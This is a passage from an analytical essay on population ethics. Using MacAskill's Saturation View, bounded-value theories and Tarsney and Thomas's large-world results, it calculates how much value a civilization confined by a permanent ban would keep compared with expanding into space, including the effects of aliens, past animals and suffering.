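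MacAskill draws a similar conclusion about futures without any ban. He thinks a future of highly diverse, utterly joyful lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if those lives covered only a minority of the possible types. His example is a world with many kinds of human-inspired lives but no inhuman, artificial or alien-like ones. If human-like experiences made up 5% of the landscape by weight, a ban that allowed only these would keep f at or below 0.05, and going ahead could be right at a 95% risk of extinction.

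This holds only if the expanding civilization would create the missing kinds. If it also stayed human-like, both futures would lack the same kinds, and their absence would not affect the comparison. Types depend on what experiences are like, not on what a mind is made of, so a ban on digital minds reduces variety only to the extent that biological minds could never have the same experiences.

Valuing variety can also favor restraint. MacAskill notes that if everyone in an expanding civilization tries to live as well as possible, they may all converge on the same best life. In the nine-cell model, such an expansion is worth less than 6, and a confined civilization with 20 units of wellbeing spread over the eight outer types is better even if expansion is perfectly safe. MacAskill suggests that people who value variety could avoid this convergence by agreeing to live differently from one another.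 A ban on digital minds would prevent it more crudely, by removing the technology that makes perfect copying possible.

### Whether one solar system is enough

The nine-cell model has far too few types to show how much space a civilization needs. MacAskill thinks that coming close to the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so he assumes that any single one covers a tiny part of the landscape. He also assumes that value grows almost in proportion to wellbeing until very similar lives become extremely numerous, and gives about 10³⁶ copies as an illustrative threshold.

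A simplified calculation shows what these assumptions imply. Divide the landscape into M equal regions, let each life light exactly one of them, and suppose that a region reaches half its limit when it contains h equally good lives. A civilization that spreads L lives evenly has L/M in each region, so it achieves

(L/M)/(L/M + h) = L/(L + M × h)

of the maximum. This is the bounded function once more, with its half-saturation point at M × h. The table takes M to be 10²⁴, counts lives as before (10²⁷ for the solar system, 10¹⁶ for Earth and 10⁴⁹ for the accessible universe), and assumes that neither civilization is missing any kinds of life.

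| Similar lives needed to half-fill a region (h) | f, solar system (calculated) | f, Earth alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁻²² | 10⁻³³ |

With h at 10³⁶, a civilization that fills the accessible universe is still far from running out of new kinds of life, so the results are the same as on the total view. With h at 10, a civilization that uses the whole Sun loses almost no value, while one on Earth has too few people to cover more than a tiny part of the range of possible lives.

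The result for Earth depends heavily on whether the units are whole lives or experiences, and MacAskill leans towards experiences. If each 80-year life contains 2.5 billion one-second experiences, Earth's 10¹⁶ lives contain 2.5 × 10²⁵ experiences. With M still at 10²⁴ and h at 10 experiences, f for Earth rises from a billionth to about 0.7.

The shape of φ matters less. One function MacAskill suggests stays linear to within about one part in 10,000 until a region is half full, then bends sharply. Using it raises the solar system's share from 0.99 to almost 1 in the first row, halves it in the third, and leaves the second and fourth unchanged.

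How many types there are depends on how finely the theory distinguishes them. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter describes a single life that includes friendship, love, sport, scholarship, art and moral effort at a very high level. If types are broad, copies of this life cover most of what matters, and a small civilization could come close to the maximum. If types are narrow, a monk who paints only one kind of picture adds something new, and so does every other specialized life. The commenter worries that the theory would then reward collecting permutations. The draft doesn't determine how broad or narrow types are.

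MacAskill has a reason to prefer the assumptions that are worse for restraint. He wants the Saturation View to agree with the total view except in extreme situations. A low limit for each region would make the value of new lives depend heavily on similar lives elsewhere, a drawback he is trying to reduce. But the higher the limit, the more likely it is that a solar system still counts as an ordinary situation, with almost linear returns.

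### Whether copies count at all

Some people think an exact copy of an experience adds nothing because it is not a second experience. In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom defends Duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, against Unification, the view that they have only one. Part of his argument is that Unification implies there is no moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain, since the copy would not increase the amount of pain. This seems wrong. He also argues that some unreliable or partly parallel computers could produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

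According to MacAskill, if Unification is combined with the total view, an exact copy of a blissful life adds no value, but a life that differs only in the color of a background object adds the full value of a new one. Accepting Unification would therefore not make a small civilization sufficient, because the best future would contain a vast number of lives that differ only trivially, and more resources would allow more of them. On the Saturation View, both the copy and the slightly different life add almost as much value as the original while similar lives are few, and little when such lives are already extremely common.

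One can also accept Duplication and still value copies less. Participants in an older LessWrong discussion, *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, raised this possibility by separating how many experiences there are from whether two identical experiences are twice as valuable as one. The Saturation View concerns only the second question.

### Variety that benefits no one

The philosopher Elliott Thornley commented on Forethought's newsletter that Homogeneity is obviously better, because moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone's life worse and nobody benefits from the variety. He cites a remark from Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* that what matters is how good a utopia is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

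MacAskill replies that variety is a feature of the world as a whole, like the existence of art, knowledge or wild nature, and that the Pareto principle would rule out giving any of these value of their own. He adds that a person who chooses a varied life gives up some pleasure at particular moments, and that this loss is no objection to the choice. This second reply depends on treating all lives as parts of one larger life, an idea he calls poetic and does not want to lean on too heavily.

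*The Reified Referent*, a later EA Forum post, develops Thornley's objection with two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In one world, one gets a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal, and in a second world both get the meal. The experiences are all equally good, so neither person would care which world they were in, yet the Saturation View ranks the first world higher. The post also considers the reply that other views count things nobody feels. Nobody feels the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and nobody in a sealed room feels inequality, but many people think a world where two strangers have 6 units each is better than one where they have 2 and 10. The post answers that a sum counts only feelings that exist, while the Saturation View discounts a joy because of a relationship that nobody feels. That answer works for someone who cares only about totals, but anyone who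 values equality between strangers needs a different one. Someone who accepts Thornley's objection and returns to the total view again gets an f of 10⁻²² for the solar system.

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised a worry about inequality. If a billion equal people all live moderately good lives of a similar kind, the Saturation View may favor giving any extra resources to one of them, because the world has no tycoons yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if wealth changes what the person's life is like, since wellbeing is not part of a life's type. If variety stays the same, inequality never makes the world better, and in a version of the view that gives priority to the worst off, it makes the world worse.

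The problem is more serious if whole lives are the basic units, because people with unusual lives would then have a stronger claim to help than worse-off people with common ones. This is the main reason MacAskill prefers experiences as units. Another reader of the Forethought newsletter asked whether he has less moral worth because he has an identical twin. On MacAskill's assumptions the effect would be negligible, since two similar lives are worth almost exactly twice as much as one.

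### A structure chosen for its results

The objection that matters most for the choice between restraint and expansion is that MacAskill chose the theory's structure to get the results he wanted. He says so himself, describing types, distances and sizes as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want" (an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better). A commenter on the EA Forum objected in particular to the condition on barely good experiences, because it seems just as plausible that mediocre lives come in more varieties than excellent ones, and assuming otherwise looks like an ad hoc way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

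MacAskill defends the condition by arguing that moral theories may be fitted to considered judgments, and that a future of only barely good experiences seems to lack the kinds of variety worth having. He also finds some independent support in the fact that creative insight and a sense of the sublime do not seem to come in barely good forms, while hardly any kind of experience is limited to such forms.

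Neither defense helps to fix the number of types or the limit for each region, which together determine f. Someone could choose them so that Common-sense utopia comes out at 0.8, but the result would express that intuition without adding evidence for it. The view gives a reason for value to have a limit, which is that the kinds of good experience may run out, but no reason for that limit to be within reach of one solar system.

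Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the idea that value can be mapped in advance. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways. If this is right, nobody can calculate in advance what a ban on some kinds of minds would lose, and a permanent ban would also prevent later generations from finding out.

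## Why a large universe may make bounded value behave as linear

The calculations for bounded value have so far started from an empty universe, or from one that contains only the hundred billion people who have already lived. A limit on value then leaves plenty of room for what a confined civilization adds. There is less room if the limit covers the whole universe and other populations have already produced most of the value it allows. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this point in a four-step argument that many bounded views recommend the same choices as linear ones.

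1. The most natural way to limit value is to limit the value of the universe as a whole.
2. The universe probably contains vast populations that we cannot affect. On leading cosmological theories, the part we can observe is tiny compared with the whole, which may be infinite, so alien civilizations very likely exist somewhere.
3. Whatever our civilization does therefore changes the total only slightly.
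4. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so within our reach value grows in proportion to resources.

If all four steps hold, a civilization confined to one of 10²² star systems keeps about 10⁻²² of the value, the same share it would keep if value had no upper bound.

### How other populations move us along the curve

Take the bounded function x/(x + k), and suppose that B star systems elsewhere are in good use whatever we do. They are the background. A confined civilization raises the total from B to B + 1, and a successful expansion raises it from B to B + 10²². Dividing the first gain in value by the second gives

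f = (B + k + 10²²) / (10²² × (B + k + 1)).

This is the formula for an empty universe with k replaced by B + k, so each star system in good use elsewhere raises the half-saturation point by one. In the table, k is 0.01, the value most favorable to restraint in the earlier calculations.

| Star systems in good use elsewhere (B) | f (calculated) | p* (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
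| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 10²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | almost 100% |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻²² | almost 100% |

One other civilization the size of a solar system is enough to halve the share of value a restrained civilization keeps. The restrained civilization loses nearly all the value once the background is much larger than a single star system, even though value becomes fully linear only when the background is much larger than the accessible universe.

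The fourth step doesn't hold for every bounded function, because whether a stretch counts as short depends on how quickly the curve bends. The curve x/(x + k) bends more gently further out, so a large background straightens it. The curve 1 − e^(−x/k) bends just as sharply everywhere, relative to its slope. A background then multiplies the gains from restraint and from expansion by the same factor, which cancels out of f. With k at 0.01, f is almost 1 no matter how many aliens there are. The hyperbolic tangent that *Beyond Existential Risk* uses as its example behaves in nearly the same way once the background is well above k.

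Someone could therefore keep a low limit on the value of the universe, choose a curve that approaches it very quickly, and still accept confinement. But if one star system elsewhere were flourishing, saving our own civilization would add only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the maximum value, so almost any other moral consideration would outweigh it.

### Tarsney and Thomas's theorem

A similar result holds for theories that do not put a limit on a total. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) compare additive theories, in which each life contributes an amount that depends only on its own wellbeing, with non-additive ones such as the average view. They prove that many non-additive theories converge to additive ones. That is, for any two populations, adding a large enough background population to both makes the non-additive theory rank them as its additive counterpart does.

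The average view shows how this works. Suppose the background has Z lives with average wellbeing c. Adding n lives with average wellbeing w changes the overall average by

n(w − c) / (n + Z).

When Z is enormous, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the option with the largest n(w − c) ranks highest. This is the critical-level view, with the critical level c equal to the average wellbeing of the background.

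The theorem also gives the size at which this happens. Write v for n(w − c), and let option 1 be the one with the larger v. The average view agrees with the critical-level view whenever

Z > (n₁v₂ − n₂v₁) / (v₁ − v₂).

Suppose a ban gives 10¹⁶ people on Earth a wellbeing of 10 each, while expansion creates 10⁴⁹ settlers at 9, and the background population averages 0. The average view then favors the ban if the background is smaller than a threshold of about 10¹⁵ lives. Above that threshold it favors expansion, because the people on Earth are too few to raise the average as much as the settlers would. If the confined civilization fills the solar system with 10²⁷ people, the threshold rises to about 10²⁶.

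Variable-value views converge to the same critical-level view. They have no general threshold, since for any population size, some versions stay close to the total view up to that size. Theories that subtract a penalty for inequality converge to prioritarian theories, which add up lives but give more weight to gains for people who are badly off. This convergence requires the whole distribution of wellbeing in the background population to stay the same as that population grows.

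Some theories weight people by their rank, from worst off to best off. Such a theory converges to the total view if its weights never fall below some positive minimum and the added lives are not worse than the worst in the background. If the weights instead shrink towards zero by a constant factor, the theory converges to one that gives absolute priority to the worst off. It then implies what Tarsney and Thomas call the Snobbish Conclusion, that adding one superb life, slightly below the best already in existence, can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives makes up for it.

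The theorem covers only choices between outcomes that are certain, so it doesn't apply to break-even probabilities, which describe gambles. Tarsney and Thomas leave gambles for later research. The theorem also adds nothing new about bounded total utilitarianism, which differs from the total view only in how it treats risk.

Even so, the result bears directly on a permanent ban. Tarsney and Thomas define an existential catastrophe as a near-term event that drastically reduces the number of future people, and they mention surviving on Earth but being kept from the stars as an example. In their illustration, avoiding the catastrophe adds 10¹⁷ future people with a wellbeing of 2, and the alternative raises ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5. With no background population, the average view makes avoiding the catastrophe about twice as valuable as the alternative. A large background population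 makes the average view sensitive to the number of people added. Avoiding the catastrophe is then about 4,000 times as valuable with a background of 10¹³ lives averaging 0, and about 40 million times with 10²⁰, almost exactly the critical-level figure.

### Whether past lives and animals are enough

The size of the real background depends on whether animals count, in addition to the 10¹¹ humans of the past. Tarsney and Thomas estimate the number of past mammals by assuming that 10¹¹ have been alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them die and are replaced each year. This gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. The same method gives 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over 500 million years. They intend both assumptions to be conservative.

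On the average view, if everyone in the future is equally well off and above the background average, f is very nearly n/(n + Z) as long as a full expansion is much larger than the background. The table applies this to 10¹⁶ lives on Earth and 10²⁷ in the solar system. The last row is for a thousand alien civilizations, each with 10⁴⁹ lives, as many as ours could reach.

| Background | Lives (Z) | f, Earth alone (calculated) | f, solar system (calculated) |
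|---|---|---|---|
| Past humans | 10¹¹ | 0.99999 | almost 1 |
| Past mammals, weighted by neurons and lifespan | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 0.998 | almost 1 |
| Past mammals, counted equally | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.015 | almost 1 |
| Past vertebrates, counted equally | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.00002 | almost 1 |
| A thousand alien civilizations | 10⁵² | 10⁻³³ | 10⁻²² |

Past animals can make a ban that keeps people on Earth very bad, but only if a mouse adds as much to the size of a population as a person does. The second row discounts mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, taking mice as typical. Tarsney and Thomas resist such discounts, partly because any principle that justifies them for animals would probably also give some humans less weight than others. Someone who accepts the discounts can hold the average view and still favor confinement to Earth.

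For a civilization that uses the whole solar system, no population known to have existed is large enough to make bounded value behave as linear, so the case rests on aliens whom nobody has observed. In a 2022 version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas are highly confident that the background population is much larger than the present human population, but much less confident that it is larger than everything our future could contain. They suspect it is, because if life exists elsewhere, most of it probably lies beyond our reach.

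Who makes up the background population also matters, because its average wellbeing sets the critical level. If it consists mainly of small wild animals with short lives, the average is close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, and the average view nearly matches the total view. If advanced alien societies outnumber the animals, the average could be anything. If those societies are happier than our settlers would be, every settler would lower the average. On the average view, restraint would then be better than expansion because it adds fewer people, and extinction would be better than both.

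### Not knowing who else exists

A civilization that must decide about a ban before it knows whether aliens exist has to weigh both possibilities. If it maximizes the expected value of a bounded function, the possibility that it is alone affects the decision far more than its probability would suggest, because the civilization's actions matter much more in an empty universe than in a crowded one.

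Let k be 0.01 again. Suppose we assign a 99.9% chance to 10³⁰ star systems elsewhere being in good use and a 0.1% chance to there being none. If we are alone, confinement adds 0.99 and expansion adds 1. If we are not, even filling the accessible universe adds only about 10⁻⁴⁰. Nearly all the expected value at stake therefore comes from the unlikely case that we are alone, and f is still 0.99. Local linearity would determine f only if the chance of being alone fell to around 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody can be that sure that aliens exist.

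On the average view, the effect is weaker but in the same direction. If the background is a thousand times as large as our whole expansion, a 1% chance that it doesn't exist puts f for the solar system at about 0.9. So the second step of the argument needs much more than a high probability that the background exists, at least when the limit is low and people choose by expected value. Tarsney and Thomas note that there are good reasons for people with non-additive theories to choose in some other way, though no alternative is widely accepted.

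This defense of restraint has an odd consequence. With k at 0.01, a ban is right at a 2% risk of catastrophe while people are unsure whether anyone else exists. If astronomers then proved beyond any doubt that 10³⁰ distant star systems were flourishing, the ban would become wrong even at a 99.99% risk, although nothing on Earth would have changed.

Uncertainty about the size of the universe can also count against the linear view. Dai's (2014) blog post *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care* starts from the moral parliament, a model in which delegates for different moral theories bargain over what a person should do, and supposes that the delegates can trade votes across possible universes of different sizes. A total utilitarian delegate cares most about the largest universes. If one possible universe has 10²² star systems and an equally likely one has 10⁴⁰,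 full control of the first is worth only as much to that delegate as a 10⁻¹⁸ share of the second. The delegate would therefore gain by trading all its votes in the smaller universe for slightly more influence in the larger one.

Our universe seems to offer only finite resources, which makes it one of the small ones. As the later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* summarizes the idea, a total utilitarian might then act as if the deal had been made and give up influence here. That would make a ban easier to accept, even for someone with considerable sympathy for linear value. But no such deal took place, and the post allows that a total utilitarian may reject the argument. A delegate who already knows which universe is real gains nothing by keeping the bargain, though one might think people are bound by agreements they would have made in ignorance.

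### Limiting only what we add

The direct way to avoid the local-linearity argument is to apply the limit to our own contribution. On a difference-making view, x is only what our civilization adds to the universe. The first row of the table for k = 0.01 then applies whatever aliens do, and f is 0.99. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a modest future can satisfy a bounded view only if the view takes this form and its limit is low enough for us to get near it with the resources of the accessible universe.

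They object that such views can prefer a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. MacAskill had earlier written *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024) with Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas and Andreas Mogensen.

A coin toss is enough to produce a violation. Suppose that on heads nothing flourishes elsewhere, that on tails a distant civilization has ten flourishing star systems, and that we can choose between two plans.

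| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Star systems that plan A adds | 20 | 20 |
| Star systems that plan B adds | 31 | 11 |
| Total in the universe with plan A | 20 | 30 |
| Total in the universe with plan B | 31 | 21 |

Plan A gives the universe an even chance of having 20 or 30 flourishing systems, and plan B gives it an even chance of having 21 or 31, which is plainly better. But if value is x/(x + 10) and x is only what we add, plan A has an expected value of 0.67 and plan B has 0.64. Plan A is therefore better on the difference-making view, because plan B makes our contribution uneven, even though the unevenness makes up for what happens elsewhere.

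The same caution does more damage when many civilizations share it. Suppose there are a thousand civilizations, each in its own part of the universe, and each able to expand to 10²² star systems at an independent 2% risk of extinction. With k at 0.01, the break-even probability is 1%, so they all stay home and the universe ends up with a thousand flourishing star systems. If they had all expanded, about twenty would have died out and the rest would have filled their regions. Anyone who wants the universe to go well should want them all to take the risk, but on the difference-making view each of them should stay home.

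A related proposal evaluates only the lives that might exist in our causal future, which leaves out the past as well as distant galaxies. Tarsney and Thomas show that this can put people with identical values in conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben each want the highest average wellbeing in their own future. Ann acts first and must create either one person at wellbeing 0, who will be gone by the time Ben chooses, or one person at −1, who will live after he does. Ben then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one person at 6.

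- If Ann picks the person at 0, Ben ignores them and creates the one person at 6. Ann's average is 3.
- If Ann picks the person at −1, Ben creates the three people at 5 to dilute the bad life. Ann's average is 3.5.

Ann therefore creates the person with a bad life. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 by Ann's count and 5 by Ben's. But Ben will not choose the three at 5 once the person at 0 is gone.

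Leaving out the past has one advantage for a ban, which is that p* takes much longer to reach 50%. Suppose the half-saturation point is 10¹² lives. Under a fixed limit on the value of all history, p* reaches 50% halfway through the confined civilization's 10¹⁶ lives. If every generation starts counting from zero, p* reaches 50% only when 10¹² lives remain, in the last 0.01% of the civilization's history. The drawback is that each generation measures value on its own scale, as Ann and Ben do, so the people who impose a ban and the people who inherit it may disagree about trades between their two periods.

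### Ancient Egypt and separability

Difference-making views are attractive partly because they make distant lives irrelevant. Separability also makes them irrelevant, without changing what counts as a good universe. A theory is separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. Lives that exist either way can then be left out of the comparison. The total and critical-level views are separable, but the average view is not. Bounded total utilitarianism is separable for outcomes without risk, but not for gambles, because the number of distant lives can affect which of two gambles is better.

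The standard objection to a non-separable theory such as the average view is that whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives are part of the average. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, an article on average views, calls this the "Egyptology" objection and lists it among the chief drawbacks that the philosopher Grill hoped to avoid with a modified version of the view.

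The objection implies that a civilization deciding whether to ban a dangerous technology would have to settle what it was like to be an extinct animal. Suppose value has a limit over all of history, with a half-saturation point of 10¹² lives, and Earth has 10¹⁶ lives to come. Counting only past humans, p* is about 0.01%. If paleontologists then showed that 10¹⁷ extinct animals had lives as rich as ours, f would fall to 0.09 and p* would rise to 91%.

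A large background population only partly answers the objection. In a universe that already contains 10⁵² lives, a few million Egyptians more or less make no difference to any choice, and the average view behaves almost like a separable one. But its critical level converges to the average wellbeing of lives we cannot affect, so that average still determines whether creating people is good.

It also lets others manipulate people who hold such theories. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way holds the average view, while the inhabitants of the Andromeda galaxy hold the total view and want us to act on it. The Andromedans could breed quintillions of small animals with bland, brief lives and send us proof. Average wellbeing in the background population would then be near zero, and under our own theory we should do roughly what is best on the total view. This could undermine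 a confined civilization's ban even if no ships arrived. We could not influence the Andromedans in the same way, because nothing we did at home would change what they thought best.

### The Saturation View's reply

On the Saturation View, value levels off as similar experiences accumulate, so lives elsewhere affect the value of ours only if they are similar to ours. Forethought's draft on the view says that the view is not separable, but that its violations of separability are "more limited and tamer" than those of other theories.

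In the simplified model with 10²⁴ regions, each life belongs to one region, so all the humans who have ever lived occupy at most 10¹¹ regions, a ten-trillionth of the total. Even if they had used up all the value in those regions, this would make no noticeable difference to a civilization that could fill the rest. Past Egyptian lives affect only the value of new lives very like them. Aliens whose experiences resemble nothing human would not affect the value of new human lives, however many aliens there were.

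Enough similar lives elsewhere bring the problem back. If each region already contains b lives, the number needed to half-fill it rises from h to h + b. In an otherwise empty universe with h at 10, our solar system keeps 0.99 of the value. One other solar system with 10²⁷ equally varied, human-like lives puts a thousand lives in each region, and our f falls to 0.50. A thousand such systems reduce it to 0.001. The plain bounded function gives the same results, because a background that covers the landscape evenly acts like a background of star systems.

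Raising h protects the view from this. At 10³⁶ similar lives per region, a background would need around 10⁶⁰ lives to have much effect, and the theory would be separable for all practical purposes. But a high h also makes value linear within our reach, with or without aliens, which removes the case for restraint. A low h favors restraint but makes its value depend on who else exists. It is also a weak defense to say that violations of separability appear only at enormous scales, because the theory was designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which itself arises only for enormous populations.

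An infinite universe makes both problems extreme. The Saturation View gives every world a definite value, even one with infinitely many inhabitants, and Forethought counts this as an advantage over the total view. But if infinitely many lives already fall in every region, each region is at its limit, and neither expansion nor restraint nor extinction changes the value of the world, so the share kept is zero divided by zero. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that when our choices affect only a finite part of an infinite world, non-additive theories should rank the results exactly as their additive counterparts do. This requires a way to define average wellbeing across an infinite population, for instance as the limit over ever larger regions of space and time. If someone accepts this suggestion, holds the average view, and expects future lives to be better than the background average, they should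 conclude that a civilization confined to its solar system in an infinite universe keeps 10⁻²² of the value.

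## How suffering and other harms change the comparison

Most of the calculations so far treat the future as a quantity of good lives, but a real civilization would also contain suffering. On the total view this changes little, because harms subtract from goods. If 1% of resources goes to harms in both the civilization that stays home and the one that expands to the stars, each loses about 2% of its value and f stays at 10⁻²². Theories that put a limit on value require a further choice, which can reverse the conclusion about a ban.

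### Two ways to apply the limit

Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, in units that cancel one for one at small scales. Let v be a bounded function that treats harms as the mirror image of goods, so v(−b) = −v(b). A theory can then apply the limit in two ways:

- joint aggregation subtracts the harms first and applies the limit to the result: v(g − b);
- separate aggregation applies the limit to goods and to harms and then combines them: v(g) + v(−b).

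Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and no bad. With v(x) = x/(x + 1), the harmless future has a value of 0.83 under both joint and separate aggregation. The mixed future is better under joint aggregation, with a value of v(9) = 0.90, but much worse under separate aggregation, with a value of 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41. Under separate aggregation, the tenth unit of good adds less than 0.01, while the first unit of bad subtracts as much as the first unit of good adds.

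Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation the more natural method. One reason to agree is that the joint method makes new suffering almost irrelevant in a very happy universe. Under joint aggregation, a civilization with a million flourishing star systems could turn one of them into a place of torture and lose only about two trillionths of the maximum value.

### One part in 10²²

Separate aggregation is extremely sensitive to harms in a large civilization. MacAskill supposes that one flourishing solar system gets the value of goods at least halfway to its limit, and that people settle all 10²² accessible star systems but put one part in 10²² of their resources to bad use. The harms then add up to one star system's worth, which takes them halfway to their own limit. Even if the goods are almost perfect, the future achieves no more than about half of what was possible. One part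 in 10²² of the world's wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

The next table applies this to a ban, using v(x) = x/(x + 1) with x measured in star systems, so the half-saturation point is one star system. The figures are direct calculations, not published estimates. They apply the limit to what our own civilization adds and assume that the ban is safe and that both civilizations have the same share of harms.

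| Share of resources going to harms | One star system, either method | 10²² star systems, separate | p*, separate | 10²² star systems, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | almost 1 | 50% | almost 1 |
| 10⁻²² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | almost 1 |
| 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.50 | 0.33 | restraint better at any risk | almost 1 |
| One in a million | 0.50 | 10⁻¹⁶ | restraint better at any risk | almost 1 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 10⁻²⁰ | restraint better at any risk | almost 1 |

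Under joint aggregation, p* stays at about 50% in every row. Under separate aggregation, a risk-free expansion is no better than confinement if there is even one star system's worth of harm anywhere, and with 1% harms it is barely better than extinction. The confined civilization has the same proportion of harms but loses almost no value, because its harms are still far from their limit.

However, separate aggregation doesn't favor confinement to a single star. If a constant share s of resources goes to harms, value is highest when the civilization fills 1/√(s(1 − s)) star systems. With 1% harms, that is ten star systems, with a value of 0.82. If harms take one part in a million, it is a thousand star systems. Filling all 10²² would be best only if harms took less than about one part in 10⁴⁴. Lowering the cap on value shrinks these sizes in proportion, so with a half-saturation point of 0.01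 and 1% harms, the best civilization uses a tenth of one star's resources.

An expanding civilization is unlikely to keep harms anywhere near as low as one part in 10²². Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people today raise tens of billions of animals a year in misery, and that this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Space settlement could also make harms harder to correct. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, different groups may divide the galaxies among themselves, and a few people may even try to produce as much bad as possible. The paper adds that a group holding a star system could plausibly defend it against much stronger attackers. The rest of civilization might then be unable to stop one group's cruelty, and a group with a billionth of all star systems would hold ten trillion of them.

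### The tipping point in joint aggregation

Joint aggregation avoids giving small harms so much weight, but it can give tiny changes too much weight in another way. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future with a million galaxies of bads and just enough galaxies of goods to cancel them, plus one Common-sense utopia around a single star. Adding the utopia turns a future exactly as good as extinction into one that counts as mostly great, although one star among so many galaxies seems far too little to make that difference.

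Few expanding civilizations would come so close to an exact balance. Joint aggregation therefore makes almost every large future worth nearly 1 or, if the limit on bads mirrors the limit on goods, nearly −1. In that mirrored case, if harms outweigh goods with probability w, expansion has an expected value of about 1 − 2w. If f is 0.8, a w of 10% makes restraint as good as an expansion with no risk of extinction.

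This assumes the confined civilization is sure to be good. If it would go wrong in the same cases and then be worth −0.8, the shared errors cancel out and p* returns to 20%.

### Common-sense Infernotopia

Both calculations assume a limit to how bad a future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill think any limit low enough to matter is implausible, however a theory combines goods and harms.

Suppose that a million star systems contain nothing but suffering. With separate aggregation and x/(x + 1), multiplying the suffering a millionfold lowers value by only about a millionth. The happiness of a hundred-thousandth of a star system would more than make up for it. With joint aggregation, it would be right to accept a 50% chance of the same increase in return for a 50% chance of enough good to cancel the existing suffering, because the expected value would rise from about −1 to about −0.5.

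*Beyond Existential Risk* makes the same point with a future called Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen or create a powerful technology. The technology will either end civilization painlessly before the suffering starts or lead to an infernotopia with ten times as many beings.

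The paper finds it fairly plausible that the larger hell is ten times as bad. If so, the technology is worth creating only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. Under the bounded function, by contrast, with a half-saturation point of one star system, creating the technology is right as long as that chance is below 55%. With a half-saturation point of 0.01 star systems, the figure most favorable to restraint in the earlier calculations, it is right even if the chance is 99%.

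The paper concludes that badness has no lower limit, since it seems possible to make any hell twice as bad by making it much bigger. By contrast, it notes that a wonderful society ten times larger does not seem close to ten times better. This difference gives some support to an upper limit on goods alone. If people undervalued larger utopias only because they cannot picture large numbers, they should also underestimate how bad larger hells are. But a factor of ten is easy to picture, and the judgment may not carry over to a factor of 10²².

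Forethought's draft on the Saturation View leaves the treatment of suffering open. By default, it aggregates happiness and suffering separately and gives both the same limits. In the nine-cell model, adding 4 units of suffering in a corner type to the example worth 4 reduces its value to 2. But however many beings experience that type of suffering, they can never subtract more than 4 from a maximum of 9. The limit on suffering is also necessary for the draft's argument that the view avoids fanaticism, which depends on value having a limit in both directions.

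### Limited goods and unlimited harms

Removing only the lower limit lets the badness of bad lives keep growing while the value of good lives levels off, so a population with a fixed mix of the two can be very good when it is small and very bad when it is large. Parfit's example of the crowded century showed this for a limit within each period. Beard and Kaczmarek show in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that the absurdity remains when the limit applies across all space and time. It could then be good that there is life on Earth, despite the suffering here, but bad if there were also life on many other planets where nobody was worse off.

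If harms count in full, value is g/(g + 1) − b. Suppose also that one life in ten billion is not worth living, which is Parfit's proportion, and that each such life is as bad as an ordinary life is good. A single star system then has a value of about 0.5, ten billion star systems with the same mix are worth about 0, and the whole accessible universe is worth about −10¹². This theory implies that a civilization in which 9,999,999,999 people out of ten billion flourish can be far worse than extinction, solely because of its size.

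Parfit responded by denying that the goodness of good lives levels off. On what he called the Simple View, each life worth living is good in itself, and the combined goodness of such lives has no upper limit. Beard and Kaczmarek observe that this makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid. Parfit could still avoid it by denying that enough mediocre lives must together be worth more than a smaller number of much better ones. But that denial does not support restraint when people would live equally well in both futures, because the Simple View then makes the expanding civilization better in proportion to its size.

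### Confinement or extinction

If goods are limited but harms are not, humanity's survival could also be bad in expectation. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that if Common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, the gap in value between extinction and the worst possible future is over 10²² times as large as the gap between extinction and the best one. Survival then has negative expected value if there is more than a one in 10²² chance that people will fill the accessible universe with suffering. The paper presents this as a problem for such theories, not as a recommendation of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill likewise find it strange that the bounded theory on which good futures are easiest to reach is also unusually likely to favor extinction.

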